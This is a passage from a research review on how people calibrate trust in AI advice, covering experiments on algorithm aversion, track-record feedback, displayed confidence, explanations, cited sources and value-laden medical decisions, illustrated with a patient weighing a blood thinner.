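Logg and Schlund proposed in a 2024 working paper that people show aversion to algorithms when they answer hypothetical questions and appreciation when they make real judgements. The experiments in the table fit that idea only loosely, since people showed aversion in their behaviour in the Facebook advert experiment but little of it in their stated choices in the study by Schaap and colleagues.

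The meta-analyses don't settle whether people are less averse to AI when their actual behaviour is measured. Zehnle and colleagues found an average aversion of d = −0.14 for measured behaviour and −0.23 for everything else, but the difference was not significant. They conclude that aversion shrinks as studies become more realistic. Yet studies with real incentives did not differ significantly from those without, and field studies found slightly more aversion than other studies (−0.25 against −0.21). Qin and colleagues found a stronger preference for AI in attitudes than in behaviour, the opposite of what Logg and Schlund's explanation predicts.

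People's stated preferences are also a poor guide to what each person will do. Schaap and colleagues cite an experiment by Himmelstein and Budescu in which people's preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice did not predict whether or how they used that advice. A patient who says that only a doctor should advise on blood thinners might still be swayed by a chatbot's recommendation.

### When the impression is wrong

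People's preferences partly follow performance. Zehnle and colleagues found an average d of −0.53 when the AI performed worse than the human, −0.23 when it performed equally well and −0.11 when it performed better. But 275 of the 440 effect sizes came with no such comparison. Chatbot users often have no comparison either, so they have to go by what kind of task it seems to be.

When a task seems objective, people can trust AI with it too much. Copying a quotation seems objective, yet some of the quotations from the AI assistants in the BBC and EBU's news study had significant problems. The patient may likewise accept the AI's search of the medical record without question, because finding a note about a bleed seems like clerical work. If the search misses a second bleed, nothing in the answer will look subjective enough to make the patient suspicious.

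The feeling that a task is personal can also make people trust AI too little. A patient may want a doctor to estimate their stroke risk because every patient is different, but statistical formulas have usually matched or beaten experts at this kind of prediction. A good formula already accounts for some of those differences, such as age. The doctor may know something relevant that the formula leaves out, but the patient's feeling that the task is personal is not evidence of that.

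Patients' wish for personal treatment makes more sense for the recommendation, which depends partly on their values. But a doctor who hasn't asked about those values can't take them into account any more than an AI can.

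## How trust rises and falls with experience

A first-time user of an AI system can judge it only by its reputation and by what the task seems to require. After a while, they also have a record of how often it was right. In experiments, people adjust their reliance to that record if someone tells them which answers were correct. Without that information, people have followed an assistant that misled them four times in a row about as often as one that was right every time.

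### Keeping a record for each task

A simple rule for turning a record into an estimate is

chance that the next output is right = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2).

The rule assumes that every level of accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally likely at the start. The estimate therefore begins at 1/2 and moves towards the observed share of successes as trials accumulate. The person also has to learn the result of every trial, and the trials must be of the same kind.

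Suppose a patient has checked 20 dates that an AI retrieved from medical records, and all 20 were right. The estimated chance that the next date is right is 21/22, or 0.955. The AI has also interpreted three old findings, and a specialist later confirmed two of the interpretations. The estimated chance that the next interpretation is right is 3/5, or 0.6. This estimate is less certain because it is based on only three trials. Under the same assumptions, the 95% range for the AI's true accuracy is 0.19 to 0.93 for interpretation and 0.84 to almost 1 for retrieval.

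| Record | Right | Trials | Estimate for the next output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 20 | 20 | 0.955 |
| Interpretation | 2 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Both pooled | 22 | 23 | 0.92 |

A patient who judges the AI by one combined record for dates and interpretations will expect the next interpretation to be right 92% of the time, almost entirely because of the AI's record on dates. More experience corrects this slowly. If six of the next ten interpretations are right, an estimate based only on interpretations stays at 60%, but the combined estimate is still 83%.

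It is reasonable for patients to let some trust carry over from one task to the other, because the same model does both and a good record at one is weak evidence that its developers built it well. How much should carry over depends on how strongly accuracy at the two tasks is correlated across AI systems, which few patients would know.

The rule also shows why a good reputation is easier to lose than to regain. If the 21st date is wrong, the estimate for retrieval falls from 0.955 to 0.913, and it takes 21 correct dates in a row to bring it back, so someone who is slow to trust an AI again after an error isn't necessarily biased.

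### Algorithm aversion after errors

The best-known evidence on how people react to a machine's mistakes comes from studies of statistical models. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which people chose between a human's forecasts and a model's. In one, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done, based on information such as test scores and work experience. Some participants first made 15 forecasts and saw how accurate they were, some saw how accurate the model's forecasts were for 15 students, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

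The model was more accurate than the humans in all five studies. Yet participants who had seen it perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, and argue that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake. For example, drivers who pick a slow route will probably forgive themselves, but might stop using a satnav that picked the same one.

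People who expected a model to be nearly perfect have reason to trust it less after seeing it err. But the bonus depended on which forecaster was better, and participants who had seen both records had the information they needed to choose.

These findings may have little bearing on chatbots. The model in these studies gave a number with no argument for it, while a chatbot can produce a long argument for a wrong answer. Participants in the admissions study also had to accept all ten of the model's forecasts or none, but a chatbot's user can accept one answer and reject the next.

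### Five conversations with an assistant

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how people learn from an adviser's track record when the adviser can argue. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two options and a known correct answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether right or wrong. After each conversation, they could change their answer.

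The assistant established a track record over the first four conversations, arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In each group, it agreed with the participant's first answer in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth conversation, the final trial, it always disagreed, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

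| Experiment and adviser | Final question | Was the adviser right on it? | Participants told the correct answers? | Switched after 4 of 4 right | After 2 of 4 | After 0 of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, GPT-4.5 | One they were unsure about | For about half of them | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, GPT-4.5 | One they were unsure about | For about half of them | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, AI conversation | One they were confidently right about | Never | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
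| 3, AI conversation | One they were confidently right about | Never | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4, GPT-5 | One they were confident about | For about half of them | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
| 4, another participant | One they were confident about | For about half of them | Yes | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

When people got feedback, they followed the assistant with the good record much more often, but without feedback the record made no detectable difference. The gap between 48% and 38% in Experiment 3 could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that people preferred the assistant that was always wrong. Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times and might have attracted different kinds of people, but the researchers assigned feedback at random in Experiment 3 and got the same result.

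The percentages describe different kinds of trial. The 61% in Experiment 1 covers both right and wrong answers from the assistant, which was right on the final question for about half the participants after being wrong in all four earlier conversations. The participants had also been so unsure of their own answers that the researchers would have expected about 40% of them to switch by chance. In Experiment 3, the assistant was wrong on every final trial and the participants had started out right, with an average confidence of 95%, so every switch was overreliance, including those by the 67% who followed the assistant with the previously perfect record.

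Even so, those 67% may have made a sensible choice. They had just seen the assistant get all four questions right, while their own first answers had been wrong on two of them. By the rule above, the assistant's chance of being right was 5/6 and their own was 3/6. A good record is useful because it leads people to follow the system when they disagree with it, but this also makes the system's rare mistakes harder to catch.

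Experiment 3 also tested a version without conversation, in which the assistant only stated an answer. People followed these hints much less often, but the hints' track record had a similar effect. With feedback, participants switched 25% of the time after four correct hints and 6% after four wrong ones. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People seem to learn how accurate a source is in much the same way whether or not it argues with them, but a source that argues persuades them more at every stage.

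### Trust that starts high

Participants relied heavily on the assistant from the first conversation, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary until it proved reliable. In Experiment 4, participants who disagreed with GPT-5 on the first question switched to its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for those who disagreed with a human adviser. Nobody had told them whether the adviser was a person or a machine, though 94% of those with GPT-5 guessed correctly afterwards.

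The researchers conclude that people lose trust in AI assistants with experience but don't gain it. The evidence for this loss is good. In Experiment 1, participants who disagreed with the always-wrong assistant switched to its answer 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. The evidence that people don't gain trust is weaker. After four correct answers, they followed GPT-5 in 90% of cases, not significantly more than the 83% at the start. But GPT-5 had been arguing for the truth in most of those first conversations, which made it easier to believe. In a fairer comparison, which the researchers had not planned in advance, reliance rose from 74% to 90%.

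A good record did little to raise trust in the human advisers. The researchers had asked these advisers, who were other participants, to defend answers they often didn't understand, so bad explanations may have cancelled out the trust they gained by being right.

Some participants noticed that something was wrong but kept relying on the assistant. During the first four conversations of Experiment 3, participants who got no feedback were much less likely to switch to a false answer than to a true one (48% against 81%). Yet they didn't become more sceptical of the source. On the final question, they followed the assistant that had argued for false answers as readily as the one that had argued for true ones. In Experiment 1, participants with feedback rated the always-wrong assistant's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, but still took its side on 61% of final questions. A review of other experiments,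 *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, likewise found that people who report less trust in a system after it makes errors don't consistently rely on it less.

These experiments may exaggerate how badly people learn without feedback. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, and all five conversations took place in one sitting. In earlier research on human advisers, people could sometimes tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback, partly by noticing who agreed with them when they were confident. In these experiments, the researchers made agreement useless as a guide by choosing questions so that participants were confidently wrong on two of the first four. A doctor who uses an AI system in their own specialty could learn something from whether it agrees with them, but a patient who knows nothing about bleeding disorders could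 not.

### Whether trust carries over between tasks

Several experiments have tested whether people judge an AI's reliability separately for each task. The most direct, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), had 240 people use one simulated AI assistant for three tasks in random order. The assistant was right on 30% of grammar checks, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. In each of the ten rounds per task, participants decided whether to let the AI answer, saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

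Participants partly carried their beliefs about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. If someone's estimate at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate for the next task was 3 to 4 points higher, depending on the analysis. Once the researchers accounted for these beliefs, the AI's actual accuracy on the earlier task made no further difference. Participants who thought the AI was more accurate let it answer more often.

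Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as a departure from rational learning, which seems too strict. Participants knew they were dealing with the same assistant and could not have known that the researchers had set its accuracy separately for each task, so carrying over a third of a belief could be a sensible way to guess its accuracy on a new task. This is much less than the full pooling in the patient's example, though it could still mislead someone moving from a task the AI does well to one it does badly.

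The participants also learned slowly within each task. Before each task, they said how a single right or wrong answer would change their estimate, and the researchers used this to calculate how much the estimate should change after each round. The actual changes were about half as large. For example, after two correct interpretations out of three, another correct one should raise the patient's estimate from 0.6 to about 0.67, but someone learning at half speed would reach only 0.63.

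Slow learning can be consistent with algorithm aversion, in which people react strongly to a machine's errors. People may be slow to learn about both algorithms and human advisers and still judge the algorithm more harshly. Dietvorst and his colleagues compared reactions to an algorithm with reactions to a person, whereas the experiment that found slow learning had no human adviser.

How much trust carries over from one task to another seems to depend on how similar and how difficult the tasks are. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) found that trust in a robot transferred more between similar tasks. People who had watched a robot succeed at a difficult task trusted it with easier ones, but watching it succeed at an easy task did not lead people to trust it with difficult ones. If that holds for chatbots, seeing one retrieve information reliably should add little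 to a patient's trust in its interpretations, provided the patient understands that interpretation is harder. Patients may not notice the difference in difficulty when the chatbot gives both kinds of answer in the same confident prose.

Distrust can also spread between systems. Biswas and colleagues describe work by Richardson and others in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms.

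People still trust AI more for some tasks than for others. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used a general-purpose AI agent for five tasks. Their average trust was lowest for drafting emails (3.10) and highest for making a recommendation (3.95). They also wanted to approve the agent's emails far more than its recommendations, apparently because they could ignore a recommendation but couldn't take back an email. The students therefore trusted the agent most on the task where mistakes might be hardest to see, since a recommendation is a matter of judgement.

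The study closest to the patient's situation is by Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found trust can spread across the stages of a process when people can evaluate some stages but not others. A patient who has confirmed every date may similarly trust the AI's interpretation, even though nobody has confirmed it.

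### Why feedback is scarce for judgements

Outcome feedback (learning afterwards whether an output was correct) is often late, ambiguous or missing for judgement-level tasks. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask AI about things they don't know, which makes its mistakes hard for them to notice. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear. A failed job application could have many causes besides bad CV advice, and some historical and political questions never get a final answer.

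Even when the outcome of a decision is known, it may be weak evidence of whether the advice was good. Suppose a blood thinner would cut a patient's five-year risk of stroke from 10% to 4%. (These figures are invented, and the example ignores the risk of bleeding.) A patient who follows good advice to take the drug has a 96% chance of avoiding a stroke, and one who follows bad advice to refuse it has a 90% chance. If the patient initially thought the advice was equally likely to be good or bad, five years without a stroke should raise the chance that it was good from 50% to 0.96/(0.96 + 0.90), or about 52%.

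Trust can rise too far if people count an output as a success whenever nothing has obviously gone wrong. After two of three interpretations have been confirmed, the patient might accept ten more without checking. Counting all ten as right would raise the estimate from 0.6 to 0.87, although the patient has learned nothing new. People may not do this. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, reliance without feedback stayed level over the conversations, but it was already so high that it had little room to rise.

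We can only infer that people would also fail to learn from an AI system's record on judgement-level tasks. The questions in these experiments all had known answers, which the researchers withheld from some participants. With the old bleed, there may be no agreed answer to withhold. Either way, a user who hears a plausible argument and never finds out whether it was right is in a similar position, so it is reasonable to expect a similar result. But people may resist such arguments more when they already hold strong views, and Jones and colleagues say it isn't clear how well their findings apply to subjects such as politics and ethics.

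Users can get some feedback by testing the AI on old cases whose answers are now known. A doctor could ask it to interpret ten past bleeds for which later tests found the cause. Ten cases would give only a rough estimate of its accuracy, and a misleading one if they were easier than the current patient's, but most people have less evidence than that.

### Warnings, corrections and repair

If people can't learn a system's limits from experience, its developers could describe them at the start. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 people in the UK, who judged an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each of five groups got a different introduction. One group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the AI's assessment a great deal. The others saw only examples of confident or unconfident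 assessments, or no examples.

Only the warning about limits reliably affected how closely people's trust in individual assessments matched the AI's performance. Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. That fits the results of Jones and colleagues, because these participants never learned the correct diagnoses either. The set of cases a person saw explained much more of the variation in calibration than the introduction did. This may be partly due to how the researchers measured calibration, since they compared people's trust with an accuracy figure that also depended on the set.

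The warning that worked showed people a specific weakness, and a general caution may be less effective. Jones and colleagues told participants that the assistant might not always be correct and that they should think critically. In the experiments without feedback, most participants who were unsure of an answer still switched to the assistant's.

An AI system might also earn trust by catching other people's mistakes. Kim and colleagues had 157 people plan a course schedule with a simulated human adviser. In some versions the adviser overlooked an invalid course, and either the adviser or an AI assistant then corrected the mistake, so the final schedule was always valid. The mistake lowered people's trust in the adviser, and the AI's involvement didn't significantly reduce that loss. Seeing the AI correct the mistake didn't raise people's trust in the AI either. Each participant had only one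 session, so a longer run of corrections might have more effect. But a patient whose AI system spots that a doctor has misread the record may well trust the doctor less without trusting the AI more.

There is less evidence about how an AI system regains trust after its own mistakes. Kim and colleagues cite work by Han and Ko in which a conspicuous error sharply reduced trust and later corrections partly restored it. The slow learning that Biswas and colleagues measured would delay recovery further, since people who raise their trust only half as much as they should after each success need more successes to regain their earlier level of trust.

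Giving people some control can bring them back to an algorithm sooner. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three studies in which people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Letting people make changes restores reliance without teaching them how accurate the algorithm is. This helps when the algorithm is better than the person, as it was in those studies, but it could also make people comfortable with a bad algorithm.

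## What people go by when they cannot check the answer

People learn how far to rely on an AI system by finding out which of its answers were right. When they don't get that feedback and can't check an answer themselves, they have to go by signs such as how quickly the answer came, how fluent it is, how confident the system appears, whether it gives reasons or names a source, and whether the answer fits what they already believed.

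A cue like this is useful only to the extent that it comes more often with right answers than with wrong ones. In terms of odds,

odds that the answer is right, given the cue = odds before × (share of right answers with the cue / share of wrong answers with the cue).

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and 90% of its right answers but only 30% of its wrong ones link to a relevant page (these numbers are invented). Right answers are then three times as likely to have a link, so seeing one raises the odds that the answer is right from 4:1 to 12:1, or about 92%. If every answer has a link, seeing one is no reason to feel more confident.

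### A ready and fluent answer

Chatbots answer nearly every question in fluent prose, so readers can hardly use fluency to tell right answers from wrong ones. In the BBC and EBU's news test, the assistants almost never declined to answer, but many of their answers had significant problems.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested how readily people accept such answers, using puzzles with a tempting wrong solution. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

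In the first experiment, 359 people each attempted seven puzzles. 121 people worked alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot beside each question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one and briefly justify it. Those with access opened the chat on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

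The 79.8% overstates how many mistakes the chatbot caused. People who worked alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who followed a wrong answer would probably have given it anyway. The fall in accuracy is a better measure of the damage. Accuracy was 45.8% for people working alone and 31.5% on questions where the chatbot was set to be wrong. The 31.5% includes questions on which participants never opened the chat. If the chatbot had no effect on those, it lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points on the rest. When the chatbot was set to be right, accuracy rose to 71.0%.

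Participants could barely tell good advice from bad. They accepted the chatbot's answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong, so learning that someone had accepted an answer would multiply the odds that it was right by only 1.16 (92.7/79.8). Access to the chatbot also raised participants' average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, and those who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

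In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. When the chatbot was set to be wrong, they still answered correctly only 46% of the time, compared with 64% when they answered without it. Because the same people got both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't show which helped.

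### Giving up "I don't know"

A person who can't check an answer can still decline to give one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants that tested whether AI makes people less willing to do so. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could leave any unanswered.

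The researchers chose questions the AI would almost always get wrong, because if the advice had usually been good, following it would have been sensible and a fall in "I don't know" answers would have been hard to interpret. The results therefore don't estimate how much harm AI does in everyday use. The model was Step 3.5 Flash. Several leading models the researchers also tried were often right on five of the six questions.

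In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded answers. This time, participants without AI declined 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those with it. The later experiments added financial incentives for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

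| Experiment | Money at stake? | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, advice on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, advice on request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, advice on request, payment rule shown with each question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, advice on request, payment rule shown with each question | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
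| 4, advice shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, advice shown automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the conditions with no money at stake, AI access lowered the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. The share of wrong answers rose by even more, because people also answered questions they would otherwise have left unanswered. In the third experiment without money, wrong answers rose from 40% to 87% of all responses.

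AI access also made participants worse at judging whether their answers were right. In the second experiment, participants rated their confidence after each question. Without AI or money, they reported 30% confidence on average and were right 28% of the time. With AI, they reported 76% confidence and were right 10% of the time.

Some participants may have copied the AI's answer just to fill in the box, since nothing depended on it. But the effect largely remained when money was at stake. Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. The figures from the third experiment imply that, over the six questions, people with AI lost about 36 cents on average and people without it lost about 3 cents. When money was at stake, people with AI asked for advice less often and got more of their answers right, but they still declined to answer far less often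 than people without AI. Larger stakes might have made more difference.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. They acknowledge that people may instead have trusted the AI, or felt that a ready answer made it easier to commit to a response. Their experiments didn't vary how fluent the advice was. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people followed an answer much more often when an assistant argued for it than when it was given alone. This is some indirect evidence that fluency matters, but the assistants added arguments as well as fluent prose.

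Researchers also haven't tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" as readily when the AI is usually right. In that case, stopping would often be reasonable.

### Displayed confidence

Because models often state too much confidence, it matters whether people notice when the figures are off.

Most people do not notice when an AI's stated confidence differs from its accuracy, according to Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs, with three options for each. Participants answered first, saw the AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average displayed confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%.

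| Average displayed confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

When the AI's confidence was 10 points too high or too low, people lost about two-fifths of the benefit of its advice. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one noticed the problem.

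In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters then recognised that the AI's confidence didn't match its accuracy. But participants also trusted its predictions less, although these were as accurate as before, and rejected more good advice. Their final results did not significantly improve. They needed to correct the confidence figure without dismissing the answer. A patient who learns that an AI's "80%" means 70% should still prefer its answer to a guess of their own that is right half the time.

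Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, used a more extreme mismatch between confidence and accuracy. Their 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI labelled as having high, medium or low confidence. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on ten puzzles. The label fitted the answer on eight puzzles (high confidence when right, low when wrong), was reversed on seven, and showed medium confidence on five. After advice, participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label fitted and by 2 points when it was reversed.

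The researchers call the labels that fit "calibrated". In the terms used earlier in this report, they varied whether confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

Most of the damage came from people rejecting good advice. Fregosi and colleagues measured the ratio of rejections to acceptances when participants who were wrong at first saw a correct answer from the AI. The ratio was 0.54 when the AI's confidence fitted the answer, so people accepted it more often than not, but 6.29 when the AI showed low confidence. When the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong, most people kept their own answer, though less reliably when the AI showed high confidence (0.46 against 0.14 on the equivalent measure).

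Participants also found the advice more useful when the AI sounded sure. On a four-point scale, they rated high-confidence advice 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. Ratings differed less between fitting labels (2.21) and misleading ones (2.09). Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of these results.

### Explanations

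A system that explains its answers will usually give explanations for wrong ones too. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, the chatbot justified both right and wrong answers. An explanation therefore helps readers tell whether an answer is correct only if they can find the flaws in a bad explanation.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied explanations in fact-checking. Each of their 208 participants assessed an AI's verdicts on eight claims, including one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, participants saw the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage, and could click to read two documents the AI had based its verdict on. They then had to choose between using the verdict and doing more research, with a limit of five minutes. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, a second read an explanation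 of what had made the AI more or less certain, and a third got no explanation.

Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and explanations made no significant difference to these rates. They used 39% of wrong verdicts when given an explanation of the verdict, 32% when given an explanation of the certainty, and 36% when given neither. With about 70 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The result is consistent with the hotel review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, in which highlighted words barely changed how well people resisted wrong advice.

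The explanations did contain some information about correctness, since participants rated them more useful when the AI was right (5.3 out of 7) than when it was wrong (4.6). But these participants could compare each explanation with the documents, and some said they spotted errors in the AI's logic this way. A patient who reads only the AI's explanation of an old bleed has nothing to compare it with.

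Explanations may also make people less likely to open the documents. In the group without explanations, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. Skipping a document may be a sensible way to save time when the explanation summarises it accurately, but the reader can't know whether it does without opening the document.

### Cited sources

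Users can open a source and check the answer against it, which they can't do with the other cues. Until they do, the source's presence is only a cue, and perhaps a weak one, because the cited page often didn't support the claim in the tests by Onweller and colleagues.

Whether people open sources depends a good deal on how easy it is. Warren and colleagues report that people in earlier experiments clicked on links only 10% to 28% of the time. In their own experiment, where the documents were on the same screen, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Participants said they used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other information. In early trials, people focused so much on the documents that they paid little attention to the AI, so the researchers had to change the task. However, these participants knew that their job was to assess the AI's verdicts,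 and most chatbot users would not see their role that way.

Participants who trusted the AI more followed its verdicts more often (r = 0.425) and used the documents less (r = −0.29). Both correlations are modest, and differences in trust accounted for only about 8% of the variation in document use. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints this experiment, so the correlation of 0.425 quoted from it earlier is not a second confirmation.

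Participants rated their trust only after they had finished, so the correlations don't show whether low trust made people check the AI or checking it lowered their trust. One participant wrote that they had to check the AI because they didn't trust it, while others said they lost trust when a verdict contradicted the documents. Either way, the people who trusted the AI most would have been the least likely to find out if their trust was misplaced.

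Participants accepted correct verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones, compared with a ratio of 1.16 in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. This difference does not show that the documents helped, because the tasks were very different and every group had access to the documents. Participants could also reject a verdict without supplying a better answer.

Even a document that people read can mislead them. When Warren and colleagues left out the names of the sources, some participants looked for other signs of quality, such as statistics. The researchers warn that numbers alone seemed to make a document credible. This is a particular risk with language models, which can produce a precise figure as easily as a vague one.

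Outside the laboratory, chatbots often mention authorities without linking to them. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges in which a user replied to a chatbot's answer. Of these, 368,644 involved a claim or recommendation that someone could check. In those exchanges, 31.9% of the answers used phrases that appealed to research, experts or another authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. Answers with such phrases were hardly more likely than others to include an address.

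Both figures are imprecise. In a small check, about a third of the matches counted as appeals to authority were false. If that rate holds overall, the 31.9% would fall to about 21%. Some of the links that users saw were also missing from the records. For example, 40% of the Perplexity answers that seemed to cite something had no source left in the data. The gap is wide enough that appeals to authority probably still outnumber links, though perhaps by less than the raw figures indicate.

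Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these exchanges. Both were somewhat more common after answers that appealed to an authority, so such appeals did not simply stop users from questioning answers. In a simpler version of the analysis, the same was true of answers with web addresses. Users may ask for links mainly when they are already sceptical, and Biswas and Lin could not test whether the links caused the questions. They also could not see whether users opened links or checked elsewhere, so some who appeared to accept an answer may have looked it up first.

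### Agreement with what one already believes

People who can't check an answer can at least compare it with their own view. If a person is right with probability p on yes-or-no questions, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, then

P(right | they agree) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)).

If a person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, an answer they agree on has a 90% chance of being right. If the person is only guessing, and so is right 50% of the time, agreement leaves the chance at the AI's own 80%. If the person is right only 40% of the time, the chance falls to 73%. Someone whose hunches on a subject are usually wrong should therefore be less confident in the AI when it agrees with them, though few people would react that way.

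Shaw and Nave's puzzles come close to this case. When the chatbot was wrong, it always gave the tempting wrong answer, so it often confirmed what people first thought. The chatbot was right half the time, and people working alone were right 46% of the time. If all their mistakes were the tempting answer, an answer that matched the chatbot's would still have had a 46% chance of being right. Participants with access to the chatbot were nevertheless more confident, though the experiment doesn't show how much of that came from agreement.

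Having a view of their own doesn't always protect people from an AI's wrong answer. In the film experiments, people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have missed correct answers they would have reached without it. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that conflicting information normally makes people less confident, but their participants became more confident. They didn't record anyone's first answer, so they could not examine the conflicts directly. Jones and colleagues did record first answers, and found that after talking to an assistant, many participants gave up a correct answer they had felt sure of.

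The formula also fails when the two opinions are not independent. If a patient writes, "My bleed was a one-off, so is the drug safe for me?", the AI may base its answer on that assumption. The patient will then see the answer as a second opinion that agrees with theirs, although it relies on their own.

### When the answer is a judgement

All of these experiments used questions with known answers. Participants did not have to interpret disputed evidence or choose between risks, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well the same cues work for those kinds of judgement.

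Sources seem to lose the most usefulness as a decision moves from finding data to making judgements. The patient's medical record can establish when the old bleed happened, but seldom what it means. A study of similar patients might narrow the question by showing how often such bleeds recur. Somebody would still have to decide whether this patient is similar enough, and two specialists could cite the same study for opposite conclusions. No source can show which risk should matter more to the patient.

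An AI's displayed confidence becomes harder to test, and then harder to understand, as a decision moves from finding data to making judgements. If an AI reports 80% confidence that the cause of the bleed has gone, it could take years to find out whether such estimates are right 80% of the time. If it reports 80% confidence that the patient should take the drug, it isn't clear what the figure refers to. It could be the chance of avoiding both a stroke and a serious bleed, or the share of doctors who would give the same advice.

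Agreement with the AI means less when an interpretation is disputed, because a patient with no medical training is close to guessing. Agreement can be a reason to accept a recommendation if the AI has weighed the risks as the patient would. But a patient who dislikes taking tablets may welcome advice against the drug for reasons unrelated to strokes or bleeding.

A ready answer may do more harm with judgements than with facts, because "I don't know yet" is more often the right response. A fluent interpretation of the bleed could make waiting for an old test result seem unnecessary. Biswas and Lin's data offer weak evidence that people question chatbots less when there are fewer facts to dispute. The share of questions and objections was unusually high in 14% of conversations about technical help and 12% of those seeking information, but only 5% of those about writing. The researchers did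 not adjust these figures for other differences between the conversations.

Explanations are the exception, because they can show what an interpretation depends on, a use they don't have for simple facts. A good explanation is weak evidence that the interpretation is right, since someone could write an equally good one for the other side of a real dispute. But if the AI says it recommends the drug because a doctor treated the cause of the bleed, and because a stroke would be worse than another bleed, the patient can look up the treatment in the record and decide whether they agree about the stroke.

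## Relying on AI for choices that depend on values

Even perfect forecasts would not settle whether the patient should take the blood thinner, because the choice also depends on how bad the patient thinks each outcome would be.

### Separating forecasts from values

Suppose, with invented numbers, that these are the patient's risks over the next five years:

| | Stroke | Major bleed |
|---|---|---|
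| Without the drug | 5% | 1% |
| With the drug | 2% | 3% |

Among 100 patients like this one, the drug prevents three strokes and causes two major bleeds. If a bleed is w times as bad as a stroke, the expected harm is 5 + w without the drug and 2 + 3w with it. The drug is therefore better when

2 + 3w < 5 + w, which means w < 1.5.

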